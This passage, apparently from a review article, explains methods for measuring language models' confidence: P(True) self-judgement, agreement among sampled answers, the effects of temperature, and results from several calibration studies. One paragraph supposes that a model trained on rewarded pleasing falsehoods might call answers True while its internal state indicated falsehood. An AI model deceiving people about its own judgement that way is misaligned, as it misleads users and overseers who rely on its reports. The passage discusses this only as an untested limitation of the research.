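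Kadavath and colleagues also report the ground truth P(IK), short for "I know", which is the fraction of a model's samples that are correct. It is easy to confuse with agreement. If 20 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer and the other 10 give the right one, agreement on the most common answer is 0.67 but the ground truth P(IK) is 0.33. If all 30 give the same wrong answer, agreement is 1 and the ground truth P(IK) is 0. Unlike agreement, the ground truth P(IK) requires an answer key.

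The researchers used those fractions to train models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, from the question alone. After training only on TriviaQA, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.606 on Lambada, where it was consistently far too low. P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained similar predictors on models' internal activations. When only one of two models answered a question correctly, a model's own activations predicted its success somewhat better than the other model's activations did on factual questions, but not in mathematics.

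### The limits that the researchers name

Kadavath and colleagues expected their methods to work less well on models fine-tuned for a purpose, including RLHF models, and they didn't test how well such models judge their own sampled answers. Their evidence on sampled answers comes from five datasets, and they describe their conclusions about trends with model size as limited in power and scope.

Kadavath et al. also point out that pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, so their tests can't distinguish the truth from what people say is true. A base model that answers with a popular myth may well give that answer a high P(True) too, because its answer and its judgement both draw on the same training text. The problem would be most serious for a future system that knew things people didn't.

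All of this assumes that a model's verdict reflects what it has learned about the answer. A model that had learned to deceive, perhaps because human raters rewarded pleasing falsehoods, might call an answer True even when its internal activations indicated that it was false, and the study did not test for this.

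## How do repeated True/False verdicts work, and what does temperature do to both methods?

Kadavath and colleagues could read P(True) from token probabilities because Anthropic had built the models they were testing, but outside users often can't. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when token probabilities were unavailable for many commercial models. For ChatGPT, it estimated P(True) by asking for the verdict repeatedly and taking the share of replies that were "True".

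### Counting verdicts

To get a sampled verdict score, a user sends the same True/False prompt K times as separate requests, at a temperature above zero, and divides the number of "True" replies by K.

If the verdict is a single word and the temperature is 1, this score estimates the P(True) that the token probabilities would give. The estimate has the same sampling error as agreement over K samples, so repeating the question only adds noise for anyone who can see the probabilities. Sampling is still useful when the model reasons before its verdict, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

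The verdict score avoids the winner's curse that affects agreement, because the user chooses the answer before collecting any verdicts. The bias returns if someone reports the share of the more common verdict instead of the share of "True".

Researchers can draw all K verdicts at one temperature or pool verdicts from several. For example, a pooled score might be the number of "True" replies among thirty verdicts, with ten drawn at each of the temperatures 0.5, 1 and 2.

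### What temperature does to a one-word verdict

Suppose the model can reply only "True" or "False", each a single token. Dividing both logits by T also divides the difference between them by T, and that difference is the log-odds of "True". If p is P(True) at a temperature of 1 and q is the probability of "True" at temperature T, then:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = (1/T) × ln( p / (1 − p) )

A P(True) of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, to 81 to 1, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, giving 3 to 1. The table shows the resulting scores with unlimited verdicts:

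| P(True) at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Pooled over 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.750 | 0.879 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.551 | 0.614 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.333 | 0.197 |

Changing the temperature can therefore recalibrate the scores. If answers with a P(True) of 0.9 are right only 75 percent of the time, drawing the verdicts at a temperature of 2 lowers their expected score to 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues used the same arithmetic in their correction, with a temperature of 2.5, but applied it to probabilities they could already see.

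With sampled verdicts, it's better to choose the temperature before sampling, because rescaling afterwards can't change a unanimous result. Ten "True" replies out of ten give infinite odds, which stay infinite when divided by T. Tian and colleagues rescaled their sampled scores afterwards, and the ECE of the verdict score on trivia fell only from 0.164 to 0.159. Many unanimous verdicts would explain the small change, but Tian and colleagues don't report how many there were.

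Changing the temperature cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. In the 2022 study, nearly every arithmetic answer had a P(True) above 0.5 with the handwritten prompt, whether it was right or wrong. Raising the temperature would have moved the wrong answers' scores closer to 0.5 but not below it.

As the temperature approaches zero, every score above 0.5 becomes 1 and every score below 0.5 becomes 0. The ECE then equals the share of verdicts that are wrong. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, about 18 percent of Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on its own trivia answers were wrong, so scoring them as 0 or 1 would give an ECE of about 0.18.

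Another sampling setting, top-p, can have a similar effect. It limits sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. With a top-p of 0.7, a verdict with a P(True) of 0.75 would come out as "True" every time and score 1. Tian and colleagues kept the companies' default settings, which for Claude included a top-p of 0.7. This probably raised the agreement they measured among Claude's answers. They give no verdict scores for Claude.

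### Ten verdicts don't preserve the exact ranking

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the exact scores, because an answer with a higher P(True) than another at one temperature also has a higher one at every other temperature (except at zero, where many scores tie). Pooled scores keep the same order too. So with unlimited verdicts, neither a different temperature nor pooling can improve AUROC.

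A limited number of verdicts is different. Suppose a correct answer has a P(True) of 0.9 and a wrong one has 0.8, and the model gives ten verdicts on each:

| T | Correct answer gets more "True" replies | Tie | Chance of ranking them correctly, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

At the low temperature, both answers often get ten True verdicts out of ten and tie. At the high temperature, ties are rarer, but the two scores are closer together, so chance reverses their order more often. The best temperature depends on the scores involved, and a temperature that improves calibration may make the ranking worse.

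*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a test with graded scores instead of True/False verdicts. A language model rated 30 prompt–response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a pair's five ratings rose from 0.07 at a temperature of zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the rank correlation between the average ratings and the intended levels stayed near 0.88. This was an easy test of ranking, because the pairs came from three widely separated levels.

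### When the model reasons before its verdict

The formula for one-word verdicts fails if the model writes out its reasoning first. The chance of "True" is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(True) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(True | reasoning)

Temperature changes both parts of each term. Suppose the model chooses among three possible lines of reasoning in a single draw, and each line settles the verdict. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 0.4 and leads to "False", and the other two have probabilities of 0.3 each and lead to "True", so P(True) is 0.6. P(True) would fall to 0.53 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.39 at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the model would almost always follow the first line, and P(True) would approach 0.

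With reasoning, a lower temperature can move a score across 0.5 and change the ranking of answers. Real reasoning consists of hundreds or thousands of draws, so the effect has to be measured and can't be worked out from the score at a temperature of 1.

Different spellings of the verdict cause a small version of the same problem. "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front are often separate tokens with separate logits. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants when it computes P(True). This sum is correct at a temperature of 1, but dividing its log-odds by T doesn't give the exact probability at other temperatures.

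### How repeated verdicts behave in practice

No one seems to have published a test of sampled True/False verdicts over a range of temperatures. The closest evidence comes from LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' responses.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and five to thirty verdicts per item. The judges reasoned about two responses before picking the better one, and the confidence score was the share of verdicts that agreed. For most models, ECE was highest at temperature 0 and lowest at 0.7, and it began to rise again at higher temperatures.

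A temperature of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable starting point for this kind of judge, but not a general optimum for True/False self-judgement, because these judges reasoned first and then chose between two responses, usually from other models. Even among the judges, one temperature didn't suit every model. In the main experiments, which used ten verdicts at 0.7, the Llama judges were overconfident on JudgeBench, a set of paired correct and incorrect responses, while the Qwen judges were underconfident. Raising the temperature would probably improve calibration for the Llama judges and worsen it for the Qwen judges.

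Repeated verdicts can differ even at a temperature of zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the flip rate, how often repeated verdicts disagree, for two OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was still 50 percent. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware, which also depend on how the provider batches requests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at zero and as little as 70 percent at 1.

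This leftover variation can be useful. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), combining eight runs of a judge at a temperature of zero raised its accuracy from 72.5 to 77.1 percent. At a temperature of 1, the gain was larger, from 71.7 to 81.5 percent. The extra randomness gave the eight runs more variation to average, while the accuracy of a single run barely changed across the temperatures tested. These figures measure only accuracy, and a more accurate combined judgement may still be badly calibrated.

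### A lean towards "True"

The standard True/False prompt always lists "(A) True" first, so a preference for the first option, for the letter A or for the word "True" would push the score toward True. LLM judges have a related problem, position bias, in which the order of two responses affects which one they choose. Radharapu and colleagues tell the judge in their prompts to ignore the order.

Changing the temperature can't remove a preference for the first option. If that preference adds 1 to the log-odds of "True", an answer that would otherwise score 0.4 scores 0.64. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the score to 0.57, which is still above 0.5.

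A better remedy is to list "(A) False" first in half of the prompts. In those prompts, the same preference subtracts 1 from the log-odds, which lowers the score to 0.20. The average over both orders is 0.42, close to the original 0.4. Swapping the order doesn't help if the preference is for the word "True" itself. The prompt would then need different wording, such as asking whether the answer is wrong.

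It's unclear how large these preferences are in True/False self-judgement, but changes in wording can improve or worsen calibration. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested two prompts for P(True) on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Compared with the default prompt, an "audit" version lowered the ECE from 0.339 to 0.320 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but raised it from 0.064 to 0.080 for Phi-2. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) also found worse calibration with one pair of labels in a sentiment task, and suggested that this was because "Neg" lacks a specific token. It is therefore worth testing the labels as well as the temperature when setting up repeated verdicts.

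### What temperature does to agreement

The arithmetic for agreement is the same if each answer is a single token. Raise every answer's probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results to add up to one. For answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

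The first answer is the most common in every column, so the vote always returns the same answer, but with a different confidence. Unlike a True/False score, the leading answer's share can fall below 0.5. At very high temperatures, this share approaches one divided by the number of possible answers.

Temperature can also change which of two questions has the higher agreement. For example, a model might give two answers to one question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and ten answers to another, one with a probability of 0.55 and the other nine with 0.05 each.

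| Question | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ten answers | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

A low temperature suppresses nine unlikely alternative answers much more than one likely alternative. Even with unlimited samples, temperature can therefore change the AUROC of agreement, but not that of one-word True/False verdicts.

At a temperature close to zero, agreement is 1 on every question, so its ECE equals the error rate. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which measures uncertainty from the variation among samples, says such methods shouldn't be expected to work at all at very low temperatures.

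The power rule is exact only for one-token answers. Longer answers require a draw at every token, and several wordings or lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so temperature can change which answer is most common. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often four models solved coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples at each. On some questions, the model was always right near zero, and its success rate fell as the temperature rose. On nearly all the others, it was always wrong near zero, and its success rate rose to a peak and then fell. Some mistakes that all the samples share at a low temperature will therefore no longer be unanimous at a higher one.

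Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature on mathematics problems made single answers less accurate but, with enough samples, made the most common answer more accurate, often up to a temperature of about 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower because there were too few answers to reliably identify the one the model gives most often. Raising the temperature can therefore reduce overconfidence by lowering the agreement score while making the most common answer more accurate.

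### Agreement measured across temperatures

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the most recent temperature sweep, which used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model answered 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures, from 0.2 to 2.0, and stated its confidence with each answer.

Average agreement on the most common answer fell steadily, from 66 percent at a temperature of 0.2 to 30 percent at 2.0. The accuracy of individual answers stayed at about 37 percent up to a temperature of 1.6, then fell to 33 percent at 2.0, where 8 percent of the outputs had no readable answer. Stated confidence stayed near 50 percent throughout.

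Accuracy can stay flat while agreement falls if losses on some questions balance gains on others. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance of the first answer from 0.78 to 0.47 and raises that of the second from 0.20 to 0.33. If the first answer is right on some questions and the second is right on others, average accuracy may hardly change.

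The ECE of stated confidence was between 0.11 and 0.15 across the sweep. The study doesn't give an ECE for agreement, but the averages suggest agreement was well above accuracy at temperature 0.2 and close to it at 2.0. Matching averages wouldn't prove that agreement was calibrated. The accuracy figures are also for individual answers, and the most common answer was probably right somewhat more often.

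The agreement figures also look low. At a temperature of 2.0, the model gave an average of 3.5 distinct answers per question, so for the most common answer to average a 30 percent share, the answers would have to be split almost evenly on nearly every question. The study may have counted agreement more strictly than it describes, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

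Accuracy can stay flat across temperatures outside forecasting too. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models arithmetic problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the two instruction-tuned models barely changed, staying at about 12 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and 30 percent for Mixtral-8x7B. The accuracy of the one base model, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8 to 3.8 percent. It was also the only model that ignored the instruction to output just a number, so the test provides little evidence about base models in general.

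An older sweep did report the ECE of agreement. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) compared prompting a model to reason in words with prompting it to write a short program that computes the answer. They sampled ten responses per question from LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, on five reasoning tasks. One of these, GSM8K Hard, is a version of the GSM8K word problems with much larger numbers.

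| T | GSM8K, words | GSM8K Hard, words | Average of five tasks, words | Average of five tasks, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.418 | 0.267 | 0.208 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.230 | 0.155 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.139 | 0.103 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 0.101 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 1.0 | 0.190 | 0.070 | 0.140 | 0.130 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the best temperature is 0.5 or 0.7, and the averages support this conclusion. But the ECE was lowest at a temperature of 1 when the model reasoned in words on two of the five tasks, GSM8K Hard and a set of questions about dates. One of the other tasks had only 32 questions, too few for a reliable ECE.

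The difference between GSM8K and GSM8K Hard makes sense given the model's accuracy on each. When reasoning in words, LLaMA2-70B was right 59 to 67 percent of the time on GSM8K but only 21 to 28 percent of the time on GSM8K Hard. Agreement must be much lower on the hard problems to match accuracy, and raising the temperature lowers agreement. The best temperature for calibration therefore depends on how difficult the questions are, so a temperature chosen on one set may be wrong for another.

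The results also fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models tend to be underconfident at a temperature of 1 when they write out their reasoning. Lowering the temperature moderately would raise the agreement among their sampled answers towards their accuracy, but it would worsen the calibration of a post-trained model that is already overconfident.

### Mixing samples from several temperatures

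Choosing a temperature carefully requires questions with known answers, and pooling answers from several temperatures is a way to avoid that choice. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question, one at each of five evenly spaced temperatures from 0.1 to 1. They computed several uncertainty measures from these answers, including semantic entropy, and tested how well the measures separated right answers from wrong ones.

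The best single temperature varied widely. Semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 for Falcon-40B on trivia, at 0.3 for the same model on arithmetic word problems, and at 1.0 for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct on the same trivia. The researchers could identify the best temperature for each model and dataset only by looking at the test results. Compared with that temperature, pooling performed 3.8 percent worse on average, a fixed temperature chosen for its performance on other models and datasets performed 5.3 percent worse, and a random temperature performed 5.9 percent worse.

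Pooling is therefore a reasonable safeguard for someone who can't tune the temperature, though the advantage is small. Orly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different goal, getting at least one correct answer in K attempts. The best possible mixture of temperatures was about 10 percent better than any fixed temperature for at least some values of K, but the gain was much smaller when they tuned a single temperature to K.

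Neither study measured calibration error. Cecere and colleagues also included a version of P(True), but they varied the temperature of the answers, not of the verdicts. For one-word verdicts, pooling across temperatures can't improve ranking, except perhaps by reducing ties, and its effect on calibration depends on which temperatures are pooled. Pooling over 0.5, 1 and 2 raises a P(True) of 0.6 only to 0.61. Cecere and colleagues' five temperatures are all 1 or lower, so pooling over them would raise the same 0.6 to 0.73, which would worsen the calibration of a model that was already overconfident.

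Li and colleagues adjust the temperature during sampling, based on the answers so far, to make the vote more accurate. They draw five samples, then lower the temperature by 0.1 if the top answer's lead is small or raise it by 0.1 if the lead is large. They adjust it once more halfway through the sampling budget. On competition mathematics with twenty samples, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 34.5 to 36.5 percent, averaged over different starting temperatures.

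The adaptive procedure makes agreement less useful as a confidence score. It lowers the temperature on doubtful questions, which raises their agreement, and raises the temperature on clear ones, which reduces theirs, so the scores move closer together. A user who wants both the better vote and a usable confidence score could take the answer from the adaptive procedure, then draw fresh samples at the same temperature for every question and measure how often that answer appears.

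## Which method has the lower calibration error on the same questions?

Agreement among sampled answers usually has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than True/False self-judgement, at least in the post-trained models that researchers have tested. The gap is largest on hard questions and can disappear on easy ones. Studies differ in how they obtain the self-judgement, how many answers they sample and sometimes which answer they score, and any of these choices can affect the result.

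### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Tian and colleagues made an early comparison using the version of GPT-3.5-turbo that OpenAI offered in June 2023. They tested it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question, used a language model to decide which were equivalent, and scored the most common answer. Sampling twenty answers didn't meaningfully improve calibration. To measure self-judgement, they sampled one answer and estimated from repeated replies how often the model called it true.

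The table shows the ECE of each score. The rescaled rows use a temperature fitted to a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest.

| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| True/False verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Agreement, rescaled | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.317 |
| True/False verdicts, rescaled | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.471 |
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
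| Stated confidence, given in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Agreement among sampled answers had a lower calibration error than True/False self-judgement on all three datasets. The difference was 0.056 on SciQ but only about 0.02 on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, where it could easily be due to chance with this many questions.

Rescaling reduced the ECE of agreement by about 30 percent on every dataset but left the verdict score almost unchanged, probably because most of the verdicts were unanimous. The verdicts' Brier scores after rescaling support this explanation, since they were 0.165, 0.309 and 0.476, almost the same as the ECEs in the table.

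When every score is 0 or 1, the Brier score and the ECE both equal the share of answers that the model misjudged. Suppose a model gives 80 answers a score of 1 and 20 answers a score of 0. Sixteen of the 80 are wrong, and six of the 20 are right. Each of these 22 misjudged answers has a squared error of 1 and the others have an error of 0, so the Brier score is 0.22. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 0.22.

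GPT-3.5-turbo apparently gave the same verdict on an answer nearly every time it was asked. About 16 percent of its verdicts were wrong on trivia and 47 percent on TruthfulQA.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two methods scored different answers. The most common of ten answers tends to be right more often than a single sample. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and its confidence stays the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its ECE by a point. If choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by two points, that would account for most of agreement's lead on TriviaQA and all of it on TruthfulQA. It may not have helped much on TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat popular mistakes, but Tian and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the two sets of answers. They also tested GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model, but for those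 they compared agreement only with stated confidence.

GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence had a lower ECE than both other scores when the model gave it together with the answer. When the model gave its confidence in a second turn, the ECE nearly doubled on TriviaQA and was the highest in the table on SciQ. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most likely one gave most of the best results.

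### One response, three scores

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every method to the same response. They tested 14 configurations of open-weight models: two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, three sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking mode on and off, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each at low and high reasoning effort.

Each model gave ten responses per question at a temperature of 1. The agreement score was the fraction of the ten whose final answer matched that of the first response. For P(True), the researchers showed the model the question and its first response, offered "A. True" and "B. False", and recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter A. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to state its confidence in the same response. All three methods scored the first response, so accuracy was the same for each.

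The design slightly disadvantages the agreement method. Ten samples give a noisy score, and the first answer always matches itself, which raises confidence scores for models that are usually already overconfident. P(True) has a smaller disadvantage because the researchers used the probability of A without dividing it by the combined probability of A and B, so any probability on other tokens lowered the score.

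The study's appendix gives results for 12 of the 14 configurations on five datasets. Two of the 60 results for P(True) are identical to those for stated confidence in both ECE and Brier score, which looks like a copying error. Of the remaining 58 comparisons, agreement had the lower ECE in 52. The averages for each dataset, without the two duplicates, are:

| Dataset | Questions | Agreement lower than P(True) | Agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
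|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 600 | 12 of 12 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | 1,500 | 11 of 12 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 10 of 11 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 200 | 7 of 11 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,841 | 12 of 12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

FreshQA contains factual questions, many with answers that change over time. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult four-option science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Agreement had about half the ECE of P(True) on most of the datasets and less than a third on MMLU-Pro. It had the lower ECE in 52 of the 58 comparisons and the lower Brier score in 52, though not exactly the same 52.

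Most of the difference comes from wrong answers. Yang and colleagues plotted each score's distribution on questions that two models both got wrong. P(True) and stated confidence were often close to 1 on these questions, while agreement was more spread out and less often near 1.

Stated confidence did no better than P(True) here, although it had done well with GPT-3.5-turbo. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues asked for it in a separate prompt, since GPT-3.5-turbo was also worse calibrated when it stated its confidence after its answer.

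Averages hide how much the results vary between models:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Agreement ECE | P(True) ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | TriviaQA | 0.717 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.108 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.170 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | FreshQA | 0.361 | 0.150 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 0.333 | 0.562 | 0.335 |
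| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | LiveBench | 0.895 | 0.272 | 0.062 |

Agreement had a slightly higher calibration error than self-judgement for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA, but with 1,500 questions the difference of 0.014 could be chance. The difference for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, also in favour of self-judgement, is much larger and rather odd. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average agreement was about 0.9, the sum of its accuracy (0.333) and its ECE (0.562). On MMLU-Pro, with the same prompt, that sum is only 0.63, and the model's average agreement can't have been higher. A small model might repeat itself more on harder questions, but a difference this large could also come from a fault in the data, so the result is worth retesting before anyone tries to explain it.

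### Verdicts that are nearly always 0 or 1

For the GPT-OSS models, the Brier score and ECE of P(True) are almost equal on every dataset. On FreshQA, for example, GPT-OSS-120B at high effort scores 0.451 on both. As with GPT-3.5-turbo, this suggests that nearly all the P(True) scores are close to 0 or 1. The thinking versions of Qwen3 show the same pattern on most datasets. One plausible reason is that these models reach a verdict in their reasoning before they write the letter.

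If the scores are all close to 0 or 1, the ECE is roughly the share of answers that the model misjudges. That makes it easy to compare with a trivial rule that calls every answer true, whose ECE is the model's error rate. These are the figures for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort:

| Dataset | Accuracy | P(True) ECE | ECE if every score were 1 | Agreement ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 0.478 | 0.451 | 0.522 | 0.265 |
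| TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.191 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.813 | 0.252 | 0.187 | 0.099 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.882 | 0.218 | 0.118 | 0.065 |
| LiveBench | 0.930 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.186 |

On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, self-judgement did worse than calling every answer true. On MMLU-Pro, 11.8 percent of the answers were wrong, but the model misjudged about 21.8 percent, so at least one answer in ten was correct but scored near 0. The model may have rejected these answers, or it may have put most of its probability on a token other than A or B, which the study's formula would count as doubt. Dividing the score by the combined probability of A and B would remove the second possibility.

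A P(True) that is nearly always 0 or 1 sorts answers into only two groups, so it is of little use to someone who wants a graded confidence score.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Yang and colleagues mainly aimed to compare models, not methods. A difference in accuracy can distort the result. Across 40 comparisons between two models on one dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67. The more accurate model usually looked better calibrated.

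The researchers propose three methods of accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE) to remove this advantage. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps every question but reweights one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. In the third, both models judge the same pool of answers, including each other's.

In their TriviaQA results for Qwen2.5, weighting the answers to equalize accuracy reverses which model has the lower ECE. The 72-billion-parameter model was right 71.7 percent of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 41.4 percent. Without weighting, the ECE of P(True) was 0.174 for the larger model and 0.259 for the smaller one. To bring the larger model's weighted accuracy down to 41.4 percent, each of its correct answers gets a weight of 0.414/0.717, or 0.58, and each wrong answer gets 0.586/0.283, or 2.07. Its ECE then rises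 to 0.325.

The other two controls don't reverse the order. On the 1,003 questions where both models were right or both wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.219 for the larger model and 0.226 for the smaller. When both judged the same pool of answers, the larger model had a much lower ECE, 0.147 against 0.257. It seems to be good at judging a mixed pool of answers but too confident about its own mistakes, so which model is better calibrated depends on the intended use.

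Reversals like this were common. Yang and colleagues made 720 checks across eight pairs of models, five datasets, three confidence methods, three controls and two measures, and the controlled result reversed the original ranking in 265 of them. When they repeated the calculations on 2,000 random resamples of the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95 percent of the resamples. Reversals were much more frequent when the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

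Ding tested two models that happened to be equally accurate, so no statistical correction is needed to compare them. On 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each, the most common answer was right 48 percent of the time for both GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement (0.89 versus 0.82) and a higher ECE (0.41 versus 0.34). With only 48 questions, the difference in ECE could well be due to chance.

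These reversals don't undermine the finding that agreement had lower calibration error than P(True) in 52 of the 58 comparisons, because each comparison applies both methods to the same responses from one model. For example, both methods scored the same Qwen2.5-72B responses to TriviaQA, 71.7 percent of which were correct.

### Why agreement lost on LiveBench

Accuracy can still affect which method has the lower ECE. Agreement had the higher ECE in six comparisons. Four of these were on the LiveBench reasoning problems, and three of those four involved models that got more than 85 percent right. When nearly every answer is right, a method that gives nearly every answer a score of 1 is almost certain to have a low ECE.

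Agreement was too low on these problems. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort was right 89.5 percent of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of its ECE of 0.272. The rest must come from correct answers with too little agreement. The scoring may have caused some of this, because Yang and colleagues counted a later response with no readable answer as a disagreement, and the same solution to a puzzle can be written in more than one way.

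The study's reweighted results show what happens when wrong answers count for more. In the table, each model's answers have weights that bring its accuracy down to that of the same model with low effort or with thinking switched off:

| Model on LiveBench | Accuracy | Agreement ECE | P(True) ECE | Weighted accuracy | Agreement ECE, weighted | P(True) ECE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.895 | 0.272 | 0.062 | 0.595 | 0.093 | 0.233 |
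| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 0.930 | 0.186 | 0.045 | 0.690 | 0.087 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.855 | 0.174 | 0.130 | 0.470 | 0.080 | 0.406 |

Agreement wins in all three rows after reweighting. The calculation assumes that the model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, would be the same on harder questions, which may not be true. Even so, it suggests that P(True) won on LiveBench mainly because the models made so few mistakes there. (The fourth loss, for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, was by only 0.024 on 200 questions.)

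A user therefore can't choose a method from someone else's ECE table without checking how often the model was right.

### GPT-4.1 mini on science questions

Ding also compared the two methods, applying both to the most common answer instead of the first one. GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 GPQA questions, and Ding read P(True) from the token probabilities. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement and 0.39 for P(True). Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.32, but software could extract a number for only 39 of the 50 questions.

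This fits the pattern in the larger study, but 50 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. The ranking results were also mixed. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.19), but P(True) did slightly better on the area under the risk–coverage curve. That curve tracks the error rate among the remaining answers as the least confident are dropped.

Neither ECE is good, and Ding's larger experiment helps explain why agreement does badly on these questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, using their own prompts. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. For 28 percent of the questions, every participant who tested the model got a confident wrong answer, so rewording the prompt didn't expose the mistake.

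Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding put the options for 48 questions into two other random orders and sampled again. The most common answer was the same option text in every order for only 35 percent of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models chose the letter D about 15 percent of the time, whatever option it stood for, compared with the 25 percent expected if they chose each letter equally often.

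Fifty samples with the options in the same order can't reveal this problem, because the same preference for a letter affects all of them. Shuffling the options before each sample should give a lower and more accurate agreement score. This would require no extra samples, but none of the comparisons in this section appears to have done it when measuring the ECE of agreement.

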